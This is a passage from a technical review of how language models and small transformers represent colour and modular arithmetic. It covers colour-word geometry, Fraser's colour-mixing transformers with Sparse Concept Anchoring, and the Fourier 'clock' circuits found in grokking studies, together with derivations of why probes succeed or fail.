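where K depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. Every seasonal word then follows the same cyclic pattern, so the largest eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. Altering the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes them.

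Something similar could happen with colour. Direct associations between colour words are often poor evidence of similarity, because people write "black and white" and "red, white and blue" for other reasons. The order of the colours could instead come from words such as "tomato", "rust", "leaf" and "sea". This might also help explain why the co-occurrence vectors in the BERT study matched CIELAB weakly, since counting only words within three places captures set phrases better than topics.

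Colour is a harder case than months, though. Karkada and colleagues give the colour wheel as an example of a cyclic concept but don't test whether its words have the required symmetry. Colour words are also unevenly spaced and differ greatly in frequency, and many of the most common, including black, white, grey and brown, have no clear place on a hue circle. Measuring how much of the association between hue names depends only on hue distance, as Storan and colleagues did for months, would test the symmetry directly.

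### A loop of colour names

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a loop of colour names in vectors from a commercial OpenAI model. They put names from a large online colour survey into a sentence about an object's colour and obtained one vector for each whole text. After they reduced the vectors from 3,072 dimensions to three, the names formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

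They propose a theory of what distances mean on such a curve. It assumes that each hue has its own point, that nearby hues have nearby points, and that for nearby hues the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance d between the hues. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. If cosine similarity falls from 1 by c × d² for small d, then

distance between the vectors ≈ √(2c) × d

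Length along the curve is proportional to distance in hue, however much the curve bends, because it is the sum of many small steps. A straight line between two points cuts across the bends, so its length can misrepresent their distance in hue. RSA with straight-line distances could therefore give a low score to a model that represents hue accurately along a curved loop.

To test this, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. For dates of the year, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. For colours, they call the match with hue distance only "weakly plausible". Order and distance need separate tests, as the result for years shows. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were almost perfectly in order, but the distances between them fitted a logarithmic scale, with recent years stretched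 out, rather than calendar time.

Modell and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI model represents colour as a cycle of hues, and they contrast this with RGB. Their selection of colours makes that contrast doubtful. They removed some outliers and the names of colours with low saturation or high brightness, but colours near black, white and grey would fill in the rest of a colour space. The strong hues of an RGB cube also form a ring, as the six-hue example shows. Restoring the greys and pastels would show whether the loop is the whole structure or the edge of a larger one.

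### Colours that occur together in images

If photographs and text have similar statistics, a language model could learn something about visible colour without seeing it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues, with colour as a worked example, that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from.

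For images, Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occurred within four pixels of one another in a standard set of small photographs, and calculated each pair's PMI. For text, they took vectors for 20 colour words from RoBERTa and from a version of it trained to produce sentence vectors. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of dissimilarities into a three-dimensional map, and rotated, scaled and if necessary flipped the maps to match CIELAB. They conclude that images and text recover "roughly the *same* perceptual representation".

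They present the maps as pictures, so readers have to judge the match by eye. With 20 points and a free choice of rotation, some resemblance is easy to obtain. They avoid fitting a linear map from the language vectors to CIELAB because it would distort distances and easily overfit 20 colours. This makes their comparison stronger than the probe in the BERT study, but a shuffled control would still help show how much of the resemblance is due to chance.

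The theoretical argument is also weaker for colour words than for pixels. It assumes that each kind of data records events one to one, so that two things occur together equally often in all of them. But the word "green" covers thousands of visible colours, so text loses distinctions that a photograph keeps. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and find that longer, more detailed captions align better with images. Colours also occur together for different reasons in images and text. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours because they belong to the same surface, while writers often put contrasting colours together, as in a description of a flag. The two kinds of statistics could still agree because people write about the objects that appear in images, but the argument doesn't guarantee this.

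Image statistics also do not necessarily reflect perceptual distances. Neighbouring pixels are similar because of the physics of light and surfaces, and photographs are stored as RGB values. Agreement between text and pixel statistics would show that text contains information about the visible world, but a separate comparison would be needed to test whether the text statistics fit CIELAB better than RGB.

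### Asking a model how similar two colours are

Similarity ratings give better quantitative evidence than pictures of maps. In the study that supplied the 14 spectral colours, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of each pair ten times and averaged the answers. The correlation with human ratings was 0.89 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for every model they tested. A map made from GPT-4's ratings, with extra colours added between the original 14, reproduced the colour wheel.

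The models received the colours as hex codes, so matching digits could account for part of the correlation. The human colour ratings also came from a classic published dataset, which the models may have seen in training. Such exposure can't explain all the results across the senses, because GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.92 for musical pitch on data that Marjieh and colleagues had collected themselves.

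GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its colour ratings aren't evidence about language alone. But Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over the average of the other models was not particularly large for colour (0.15, compared with 0.16 for pitch and taste and 0.14 for consonants). They infer that the improvement came from better training on text. That is plausible, but images could still have contributed a gain for colour that happened to be about the same size as the gains in the other domains.

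Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about how the activations are arranged. The model could convert both codes to hues, use the learned fact that orange lies between red and yellow, and compute a rating in its later layers, even if similar colour codes did not have nearby activations. A model could also have well-organised activations but give poor ratings because it used the scale incorrectly. Researchers therefore have to measure the activations themselves, as the layer-by-layer studies do.

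Similarity ratings also may not behave like distances on a map. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends similarity judgments as a way to study models, but notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgments break the rules distances must obey. For example, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but people may rate a pair differently depending on which item comes first. Multidimensional scaling produces a map anyway, so finding a colour wheel doesn't establish that the ratings came from a spatial representation.

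People blind from birth can show how much language conveys about colour, because they can't have learned colour similarity by looking. Marjieh and colleagues say their findings support recent research suggesting that such people could still have a rich understanding of colour through language. That understanding may not include which colours look alike, since someone can know what colour things are, and why, without being able to place purple between red and blue. A close comparison between blind people and language models would use colour names, because hex codes would mainly test knowledge of the code. It would also have to account for direct teaching, since a blind person may have been told how the colour wheel is arranged, and a language model has almost certainly been trained on descriptions of it. Either could therefore reproduce the order without having inferred it from how people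 use colour words.

### Linguistic or perceptual?

Loyola and colleagues compared languages within each multilingual model and argue that languages can share a colour geometry that is not perceptual. In their experiments, CKA ranges from 0.15 to 0.7 between languages and from about 0 to 0.2 with CIELAB.

These figures support part of their argument. CKA behaves like a correlation between two similarity tables, so the partial correlation formula used earlier for matching digits also works here. Suppose two languages agree at 0.7 and each agrees with CIELAB at 0.2. After allowing for CIELAB, their agreement is

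(0.7 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.69

CIELAB therefore accounts for almost none of the agreement. The rest could come from a shared geometry of colour language, as Loyola and colleagues propose, or from descriptions in each language repeating the same few colour words. Loyola and colleagues also report "drift", the distance between the two languages' similarity tables. As defined, drift adds no independent evidence, because for tables scaled to size 1 it always equals √(2 − 2 × CKA).

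The difference between linguistic and perceptual structure is partly a matter of degree. People write about colours they have seen, so text statistics depend partly on vision, and languages may resemble each other because their speakers have similar eyes. The two accounts can be tested against each other where languages divide up colours differently. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (goluboj) and dark blue (sinij), while English uses "blue" for both. If a model's geometry is perceptual, two blues should be equally far apart in both languages, but if it is linguistic, two blues on opposite sides of the Russian boundary should be farther apart in Russian than in English.

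A better design would put the same hex codes into Russian and English prompts and compare the activations at the end of each code. Colour names would make the test too easy for the linguistic account, because different words have different vectors anyway. Matching digits in the hex codes would affect both languages equally, so they couldn't explain a difference between them. The researcher would compare pairs of blues that cross the Russian boundary with pairs that are equally far apart in CIELAB but don't cross it.

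Marjieh and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-4's answers rather than its activations. When they asked it in Russian to name 330 colours from their codes, goluboj was the most common answer for 33 colours and sinij for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. The model clearly adapts to the language, but it had to choose from a list of Russian words, so its answers would follow Russian categories even if its activations for the codes were the same in both languages.

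A boundary effect in the activations would be evidence against their having a geometry like CIELAB's, which is the same for everyone. Their geometry could still resemble human perception, because there is evidence that language influences how people perceive colours. The fairest comparison would be with similarity ratings for the same pairs of blues, collected separately from Russian and English speakers.

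## A small transformer trained on colour-mixing equations

Pretrained language models are trained on text that includes colour charts, RGB codes and descriptions of the colour wheel, so it is hard to tell where any colour geometry in them comes from. In 2026 Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, avoided this problem by training small transformers from random weights on equations such as "red + blue = purple". In his main experiment, each colour was a single arbitrary symbol. The model learned to mix pairs of colours it had never seen together, and a linear probe on its embeddings recovered the RGB cube.

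The cube has a simple explanation. If the model answers by averaging the vectors of the two ingredients, its answers are correct only when the vectors have the same layout as the hidden colour coordinates, apart from stretching and skewing. The result is therefore good evidence that an arithmetic rule can shape a model's vectors, but it is not evidence about how colours look.

### The equations

Fraser's main vocabulary is a grid of 216 colours, with six levels each of red, green and blue. An equation takes about five tokens: two colours, a plus sign, an equals sign and the answer, which the model learns to predict. The transformer has four layers and 64-dimensional vectors. It is a simplified version of nGPT, a design that rescales its vectors to length 1. With 216 colours, it answered held-out equations almost perfectly.

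Fraser's summaries call the answer a "mix" without giving the formula, but one of his examples points to it. In a related experiment with three-digit hex codes, orange + #2c7 = #9a4. Each digit stands for a number from 0 to 15, with a for 10 and c for 12. If orange is #f80, the orange halfway between red and yellow on the hue circle, the averages are

red: (15 + 2)/2 = 8.5

green: (8 + 12)/2 = 10

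blue: (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5

Rounding halves up gives 9, 10 and 4, which is #9a4. The rule is therefore probably to average the two colours channel by channel. Under this rule blue and yellow make grey, rather than the green that paints of those colours make.

On the 216-colour grid, many averages fall between two levels. If we number the levels from 0 to 5, the average of two levels is itself a level only when both are even or both are odd. That happens half the time in each channel, so all three averages are on the grid for only about one pair in eight. The experimenter has to round the answers to the other equations or leave those equations out.

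### The cube in the embeddings

Fraser looked for the cube by fitting linear probes to the embeddings, leaving out one colour at a time. He published the result as a picture, with a ring at each colour's true position and a dot at its predicted one. The dots form a recognisable cube, but he gave no R² or average error with it, so we can't compare the recovery numerically with results from other models.

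Overfitting is unlikely to explain the picture, because each dot comes from a probe fitted without that colour. It is harder to rule out that the model encodes only which colours are neighbours, unless the probe is fitted without a whole face of the cube.

The probe reads the embeddings, so the cube is already present before the first layer. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in a tiny transformer with two-dimensional vectors, trained on a symbolic task with digits and a plus sign. Its embedding table separates the odd digits, the even digits and the plus sign. The even digits are spread out and the odd digits are bunched together, which the paper takes as a sign that the task depends more on telling the even digits apart. In both models, training has arranged the embedding table to suit the task, so the layers have less to do.

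Fraser had already found colour geometry in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. In *Experiment 1.2*, an autoencoder compressed the RGB values of bright, saturated colours into two numbers per colour. The colours formed a wheel in the right order, with a gap where Fraser had left out the hues between teal and blue. This is less surprising than the transformer's cube, because the autoencoder received the colour values and only had to keep similar inputs close together, while the transformer's geometry has to come from the equations alone. The wheel also depended on explicit normalisation, which forces every two-dimensional vector onto a circle, according to *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, Fraser's overview of the series.

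### Why averaging produces this geometry

Attention is well suited to mixing, because its output is already a weighted average of information from other positions. Suppose that at the equals sign the model gives both ingredients equal weight, and then picks the colour whose vector matches the result:

v(mixture) = ½ v(first colour) + ½ v(second colour)

When one channel varies and the other two are held fixed, levels 0 and 2 mix to 1, so v(1) lies halfway between v(0) and v(2). Levels 1 and 3 mix to 2, so v(2) lies halfway between v(1) and v(3). The same pattern continues up to level 5, so every step has the same length and direction, and the six vectors are equally spaced along a straight line.

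The steps must also match in different parts of the cube. Write (r, g) for the levels of red and green, with blue fixed. The colours (0, 0) and (2, 2) mix to (1, 1), and so do (2, 0) and (0, 2). Therefore

v(0, 0) + v(2, 2) = v(2, 0) + v(0, 2)

This makes the four vectors the corners of a parallelogram, so adding two levels of red moves the vector by the same amount whether green is at 0 or at 2. The same argument works for every pair of channels and across the whole grid. All 216 vectors then follow from the vector for black and three steps, one per channel:

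v(r, g, b) = v(0, 0, 0) + r u(red) + g u(green) + b u(blue)

This is an affine map of the colour coordinates, and a linear probe can undo it. If the columns of a table U are the three steps, the probe is

(r, g, b) = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ [v − v(0, 0, 0)]

The inverse exists as long as no step is a combination of the other two. If one were, the cube would be flat, and some colours would lie very close together or coincide. The model would then have trouble giving the right answer, so training should discourage a flat cube.

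Fraser has not shown that his model works this way. The derivation assumes that the model gives the two ingredients equal weight, that its feed-forward networks do not change the vectors nonlinearly before they are averaged, and that the vectors it compares with its result have the same layout as the embeddings. A four-layer transformer could break any of these assumptions. For example, it could embed the colours in a curved arrangement and use its first layer to straighten them. Only the straightened activations would then have to form a cube, and a probe on the embeddings might fail. The task therefore makes a cube in the embeddings likely but does not guarantee it. Fraser's probe result suggests that his model's embeddings do form one.

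Rounding also weakens the conclusion slightly. The average only has to be closer to the right colour than to any other, so the model can still give correct answers if the cube is somewhat bent.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the embeddings could form a stretched or skewed cube. If a set of vectors satisfies the averaging rule, so does any stretched or skewed version of it, and a probe would recover the same perfect cube from all of them. The three channels play the same role in the equations, so we might expect steps of similar length along each, but checking this would require RSA or Procrustes on the raw embeddings, and Fraser's summaries report neither.

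The model also can't learn from the equations which channel is red, because swapping the red and green coordinates of every colour would leave the mixing rule the same. The axis names come from the coordinates that the researcher gives the probe.

### How a cube fits on a sphere

Fraser's model gives every embedding a length of 1, so all 216 lie on the surface of a sphere. This seems to conflict with the averaging rule, because the midpoint of two different points on a sphere is always inside it. Fraser notes that the cube is linearly decodable even though the embedding space is a hypersphere.

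One extra dimension resolves most of the conflict. Let (x, y, z) be a colour's position relative to the centre of the cube, scaled so that the corners are 0.5 from the centre. Then give the colour the vector

(x, y, z, √(1 − x² − y² − z²), 0, ..., 0)

The squares of these entries add up to 1, so every vector has the required length. The first three entries are an exact copy of the cube, and the fourth makes up the rest of the length. A linear probe can recover the cube by reading the first three entries and giving the fourth zero weight. In a trained model the cube could be rotated, so that no single dimension corresponds to red.

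Averaging is slightly inaccurate in this arrangement. The average of two vectors has the right first three entries but a length below 1, and rescaling it to length 1 moves it away from the centre of the cube. For black and pure red, the average has a length of √(11/12), about 0.957, and rescaling moves the green and blue values about 6 codes below the bottom of the scale. Neighbouring levels are 51 codes apart, so the model would still output the right colour. A smaller cube would reduce the error but also put the colours closer together.

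Straight-line distances are slightly distorted too. The distance from the central grey to a corner is 0.518 instead of 0.5, because the fourth entry also changes. The cube can therefore be perfectly decodable even though its distances are only approximately right.

### How many colours the task needs

Fraser trained models on vocabularies of 27, 64, 216 and 4,096 colours and found that 216 worked best. The table compares the four sizes, assuming evenly spaced levels and answers rounded to the nearest level.

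| Colours | Levels per channel | Pairs of different colours | Gap between levels, in codes | Largest rounding error, in codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 351 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 64 | 4 | 2,016 | 85 | 43 |
| 216 | 6 | 23,220 | 51 | 26 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 8,386,560 | 17 | 9 |

With 27 colours, the models failed on held-out equations, and Fraser concluded that the grid was too coarse to express the task properly. The small number of equations probably contributed. Another likely reason is that three levels per channel give very little information about spacing. Each channel has only three combinations of different levels: lowest with middle, middle with highest, and lowest with highest.

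The first two mix neighbouring levels. Each average is halfway between the two vectors wherever those vectors are, so the answer depends only on how the experimenter rounds. The answer to the third is the middle level, and a model that averages will get this right if it puts the middle level anywhere between the other two. The equations therefore establish the order of the three levels but hardly constrain the distances between them.

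The six levels in each channel form 15 pairs of different levels, and ten of these pairs are not neighbours. Levels 0 and 4 must average to near 2, levels 1 and 5 to near 3, and so on. These equations together force the levels into roughly even spacing, which the model can use to answer an equation it hasn't seen.

With 4,096 colours, rounding hardly matters, but the model has to learn far more symbols and distinguish colours only 17 codes apart.

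### Colours spelled out in letters and digits

Fraser points out that when each colour has its own token, the geometry is already available at layer 0, so the experiment is a poor test of what a transformer's layers can do. He therefore also trained models on colours with random but fixed names of several characters, as in "vsqv + tefq = mnih". A letter such as v occurs in many unrelated names, so its embedding can't hold the position of a colour. The layers have to work out which colour each name stands for, mix the two colours and spell the answer.

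The models learned the equations well with 216 colours, and a probe could decode the answer's RGB values at the final layer. Random spelling probably encourages this, because the first letter of "mnih" depends on the red, green and blue values together, so the model has to identify the whole colour before it can output that letter.

Hex codes led to a different solution. Probes for the separate channels showed that when a model writes a hex answer, it computes red, then green, then blue, each just before it writes the corresponding digit. It never needs all three values at once, because each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in the same position in the two ingredients. The model can therefore treat the equation as three separate averages of numbers from 0 to 15. A researcher who looked for a complete cube at one token might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned to mix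 colours.

The models trained on hex codes also learned ordinary names, spelled letter by letter. The larger ones could mix names and codes, but they couldn't answer an unseen equation with a name. Fraser added equations such as "#f00 = red" to teach the connection, but this didn't work. He first suspected that the codes were confusing the models, but later decided that there were too few named colours to serve as answers.

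In another experiment, Fraser trained a model on both names and hex codes but never put the two in the same equation. The model learned both tasks well and represented the colours differently in each. We would expect this from the derivation above, because each vocabulary needs its own consistent set of steps, but no equation requires a step of red among the names to match a step of red among the codes.

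The more puzzling result comes from a variant in which equations could contain both colour names and hex codes. The model learned to mix a name with a code, but it kept the two representations separate, storing named colours as a whole and hex colours one channel at a time. Averaging a name's vector with a code's vector would not give the right colour, so the model must either convert between them at some stage or use a separate method for mixed equations. Fraser hasn't yet found out which. The geometry therefore depends on how the colours are written as well as on the mixing rule.

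### Anchoring red

Fraser built the colour task to test a training method called Sparse Concept Anchoring, which puts a chosen concept in a known direction so that researchers don't have to search for it afterwards. According to *SCA2*, the project's public code repository, he began with colours because a small artificial task has fewer complications than a large language model, where many things other than the method could cause a failure. The method deliberately alters the colour geometry, and Fraser measured again afterwards how well that geometry could be recovered.

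Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, developed the method on colour autoencoders. It adds penalties to the training objective. The first, the anchor term, is

1 − z · v

where z is the vector for a labelled example, v is the chosen direction, and both have length 1. The penalty is 0 when the two point the same way. In the transformers, Fraser chose the first of the 64 dimensions as the direction for red. He added an anti-subspace term, which penalises every vector by the square of its first entry and so keeps other colours out of that dimension.

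The labels applied to whole equations, without marking which token was red, and covered only about 0.12 percent of the training lines. Even pure red got its label only 8 percent of the time, and similar colours sometimes got it too. The anchor term alone moved red to the right place but pulled the other colours with it, and the anti-subspace term separated them again. Fraser also let the pull concentrate on the token in each labelled equation that was already closest to the anchor, usually the red one.

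Accuracy in every anchored model stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Linear probes recovered the cube roughly as well as before, although Fraser calls this comparison noisy.

If anchoring had only rotated the cube, recovery would have been certain to survive, but Fraser's target requires more than a rotation. Red should point fully along the first dimension, and colours unlike red should have an entry near 0 there. No affine function of the RGB values can do this. If the entry is 1 for red and 0 for yellow and magenta, an affine function has to give white

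0 + 0 − 1 = −1

because white equals yellow plus magenta minus red in RGB. The first dimension must therefore hold a curved function of colour, high near red and almost flat elsewhere. Fraser's measurements resemble an S-shaped curve, which fits this. The other 63 dimensions have plenty of room for the cube, and a probe can rely on them.

Anchoring puts red further from most other colours than the cube alone would, so RSA or Procrustes could show a change even if the probe shows almost none. An average over 216 colours could also hide damage to a few. As red moves closer to the anchor, less of its vector's fixed length is left for the other dimensions, so reporting the probe's errors for the reds separately would be useful.

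### Does the model use the cube?

The model's accuracy on unseen pairs is indirect evidence that it averages the ingredients' colours. It must have some general method for mixing, and its embeddings have the layout that averaging, the simplest method, requires. An intervention would test this directly. If the model averages, raising the red level of one ingredient by two steps should make the answer one step redder.

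Fraser has not yet reported any interventions on the transformers. He plans to remove the anchored direction and expects accuracy to fall to near chance on equations involving red but stay the same on the others.

Interventions did work in the autoencoders. Fraser and Wielopolski removed each compressed vector's component along the red direction. The mean squared error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 that a middle grey output would give. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not change. They chose this model as the most selective of the best from 60 training runs, but the choice made little difference. Their selectivity score, an R² for how closely the damage to each colour follows its similarity to red, was 0.99 for the chosen model and averaged 0.95 over all the runs.

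Permanently deleting the red dimension was less reliable. In the same model, it damaged cyan as much as red. A second design kept all other colours out of the red dimension. Its best model lost only red and scored 0.98, but the average score was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The transformers may not respond in the same way as the autoencoders. The autoencoders had to pass everything through four or five dimensions, so they had little room for a second copy of red. A 64-dimensional transformer has much more room, and since its task is to name the mixture, it may also keep information about red at other positions in the equation.

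### A geometry of averaging

Fraser's main experiment does not depend on the symbols being colours. If they stood for 216 boxes in a warehouse with six aisles, six bays and six shelves, and each equation gave the box halfway between two others, only the names in the equations would change. Training from the same random start would produce exactly the same vectors, and the same probe would recover the layout of the warehouse. Fraser and Wielopolski say in their autoencoder paper that they make no claim about human perception of colour, and the same caution applies to the transformers.

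A different mixing rule would also give a different geometry for the same colours. If the equations averaged amounts of light instead of screen codes, black and white would mix to a grey with a code of about 186 instead of 128. The vectors for the six levels would no longer be evenly spaced, and the gap between the top two would be about 13 times the gap between the bottom two. A linear probe for the codes would still reach an R² of about 0.90, because codes and light rise together. A good picture of a cube is therefore not enough to identify the rule, and comparing probes for codes and for light would be a better test.

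Language models can also pick up hidden grids from arbitrary words without further training. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model read long sequences of words generated by a random walk on a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each of the 16 positions had its own four words and produced one of them at random, so the model had to work out which words belonged together. It learned to score words from neighbouring positions differently from words from more distant ones. This is weaker than recovering coordinates, because knowing which positions are neighbours doesn't determine the distances between them. The result still suggests that a model can find a hidden grid without colours or equations, as long as the sequences it reads depend on one.

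The evidence for Fraser's cube comes from a single researcher. Fraser and Wielopolski published the autoencoder work in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop, but the transformer experiments have not been peer reviewed. Fraser had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run experiments and draft reports, which he then edited. But he has made the code public, and he set the hypotheses for all six anchoring experiments before running them and reported that several had failed. The models are small enough for others to repeat the work with little compute.

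The main result is plausible even without a replication, because averaging gives a clear reason to expect it. By the same reasoning, the result should not hold if the levels wrapped round, so that one step above 5 led back to 0. Equal steps along a straight line never return to the start, so the model would need to arrange the levels in a different shape.

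## Transformers trained on modular addition

Small transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap round at a fixed number, tend to arrange the numbers on circles rather than along a line. These circles are easy to miss because consecutive numbers are usually far apart on them. A linear probe for the number can therefore score close to 0 even when the model arranges the numbers precisely and answers every equation correctly.

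In the standard task, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and sums wrap round to 0 at p. Many studies use p = 113, where 100 + 20 = 7. As with Fraser's colours, each number is an arbitrary symbol, so the model has only the equations to learn from.

### Delayed generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on some of the equations in a binary operation's table and tested them on the rest. For division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, the model fitted the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the held-out equations. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". The delay affects when to look for a geometry, because a model that has just fitted its training data may only have memorised the answers.

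Power and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. When they joined each number to the one 8 higher, the lines formed a ring. If the modulus p was 97, as in their other modular tasks, a circle with consecutive numbers 12 places apart would explain the ring. Adding 8 would then move a number 96 places, one short of a full turn, so the joined numbers would be neighbours on the circle.

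### Why a straight line cannot wrap round

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simpler model that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that gives the answer. The decoder has to give the same answer for 6 + 8 as for 5 + 9. This is easiest if

v(6) + v(8) = v(5) + v(9)

which makes the four vectors a parallelogram, as in the colour cube. With enough parallelograms, the numbers have to lie at equal intervals along a line. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues predicted that this would happen once the training set contained about 40 percent of the pairs, and their trained networks changed behaviour at about that point.

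The same argument fails if the sums wrap round at 113. Since 112 + 1 and 0 + 0 have the same answer, the step from 112 back to 0 would have to equal every other step. On a straight line, this is possible only if every number is at the same point. In the toy model, with p = 11, the embeddings formed a circle instead.

A circle works because the direction of the average of two vectors on it gives the answer. If the numbers a and b are at angles A and B on a circle of radius 1, their average points along (A + B)/2 or exactly the opposite way, and its length is |cos((A − B)/2)|. The length depends on which pair was averaged. Unlike a linear map, the decoder can ignore the length by dividing the plane into slices that meet at the centre, with two opposite slices for each answer.

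In the colour-mixing task, by contrast, the average can itself be the vector for the answer. Averaging therefore favours a flat arrangement, while wrap-around addition favours circles followed by a nonlinear step. Liu and colleagues tested this difference most directly, because they used the same kind of model for both rules. But the embeddings they plotted had only two dimensions, so few other shapes were possible.

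### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a trained transformer adds modulo 113. They trained a one-layer model with 128-dimensional embeddings on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The embedding of a number a contains the cosine and sine of an angle

A = 2πka/113

for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. This model used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and feed-forward parts of the layer then combine the angles of the two numbers, using the identities

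cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer c, at angle C, by summing cos(A + B − C) over the five frequencies. The correct answer gets the highest score. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is the same as 90, the angle of 3.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, since the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours on the circle would score 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the margin because two numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

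The evidence for this account includes interventions, which most of the colour studies lack. The five cosines explain 95 percent of the variance in the model's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed every other frequency from those scores, the model's loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions in the feed-forward layer that carry the five cosines and sines, the model did worse than random guessing. The model therefore uses the geometry that can be decoded from it.

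They also tracked the algorithm during training:

| Training epochs | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorisation | the model fits its training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | circuit formation | the trigonometric algorithm develops, but test performance stays poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | cleanup | the model loses its memorised answers, and test performance suddenly improves |

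Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. This favours the algorithm, which needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their models did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. Later studies have found models that did, but under different conditions, such as training on 80 percent of the pairs.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), some models learn an alternative called the "pizza" instead of the method described here, known as the "clock", and one model can run several algorithms in parallel. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to other group operations, such as combining permutations, which need a more general tool than the Fourier transforms used here.

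### When a linear probe finds almost nothing

At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k places apart on a circle with 113 places. At frequency 14, for example, 0 is at place 0, 1 is at place 14, 2 is at place 28, and 8 is at place 112, next to 0. Park, Kim and Kim (2024) point out in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* that any frequency with no factor in common with the modulus p works equally well for addition. Here p is 113, which is prime, so every frequency from 1 to 112 qualifies, and the equations don't favour the one that puts the numbers in their usual order.

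Suppose that an embedding contains only the cosine and sine at frequency k, and we fit a linear probe to predict the number itself, from 0 to p − 1. The probe explains this share of the variance:

R² = 6 / [(p² − 1) sin²(πk/p)]

Waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of numbers, so their shares can be added. The table gives results for the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found, with frequency 1 for comparison.

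| Frequency | Numbers next to each other differ by | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 14 | 8 | 0.33% |
| 35 | 42 | 0.07% |
| 41 | 11 | 0.06% |
| 42 | 35 | 0.06% |
| 52 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 together | – | about 0.6% |

The 61 percent for frequency 1 is the limit found earlier for a probe that predicts hue in degrees from a perfect hue circle. The 0.6 percent is worse than chance, because the same ten-dimensional probe fitted to shuffled numbers would explain 10/112 of the variance on average, or about 9 percent. A researcher who saw the real labels score below this control could easily conclude that the embeddings contain no information about the numbers.

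A circular probe at frequency 14 recovers every number exactly. If the probe's angle corresponds to place s on the circle, the number is the remainder when 105 × s is divided by 113, because 14 × 105 is one more than a multiple of 113. For instance, place 28 gives 2. A circular probe would fail completely at a frequency that the embedding doesn't contain, such as 15. The researcher therefore has to know the frequency as well as the shape, and can find the frequency with a Fourier transform of the embedding table, which measures how strongly each frequency is present.

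Multiplication can mislead researchers in a similar way. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, counting from 0. For example, 3 and 6 are at positions 1 and 3, so their product is the number at position 4, which is also 4 (3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7). Power and colleagues noted that, for a network given numbers as arbitrary symbols, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

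A circle for multiplication should therefore follow the order of the powers. A Fourier transform in the usual number order shows many frequencies and no obvious pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this led earlier work to suggest that models multiply by a different, less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used a transform based on the order of the powers and found only a few frequencies in the embeddings, as with addition. Low scores from either method can mean that the researcher chose the wrong target, not that the model lacks structure.

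### Networks that use every frequency

Training on modular addition doesn't always produce circles that are easy to see. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a single hidden layer and no attention. They proved that, with enough neurons, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers (for a given size of weights) uses a single frequency in each neuron and every frequency somewhere in the network. When they trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

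With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. If a network gives them all equal strength, the squared distance between the vectors for numbers a and b is proportional to the sum over k of

1 − cos(2πk(a − b)/113)

which is 56.5 for every pair of different numbers. All the numbers are then equally far apart. Each frequency still forms a perfect circle in its own plane, but RSA would find no geometry at all. With 112 dimensions for 113 numbers, an unpenalised linear probe would fit perfectly but fail on a number left out of the fit.

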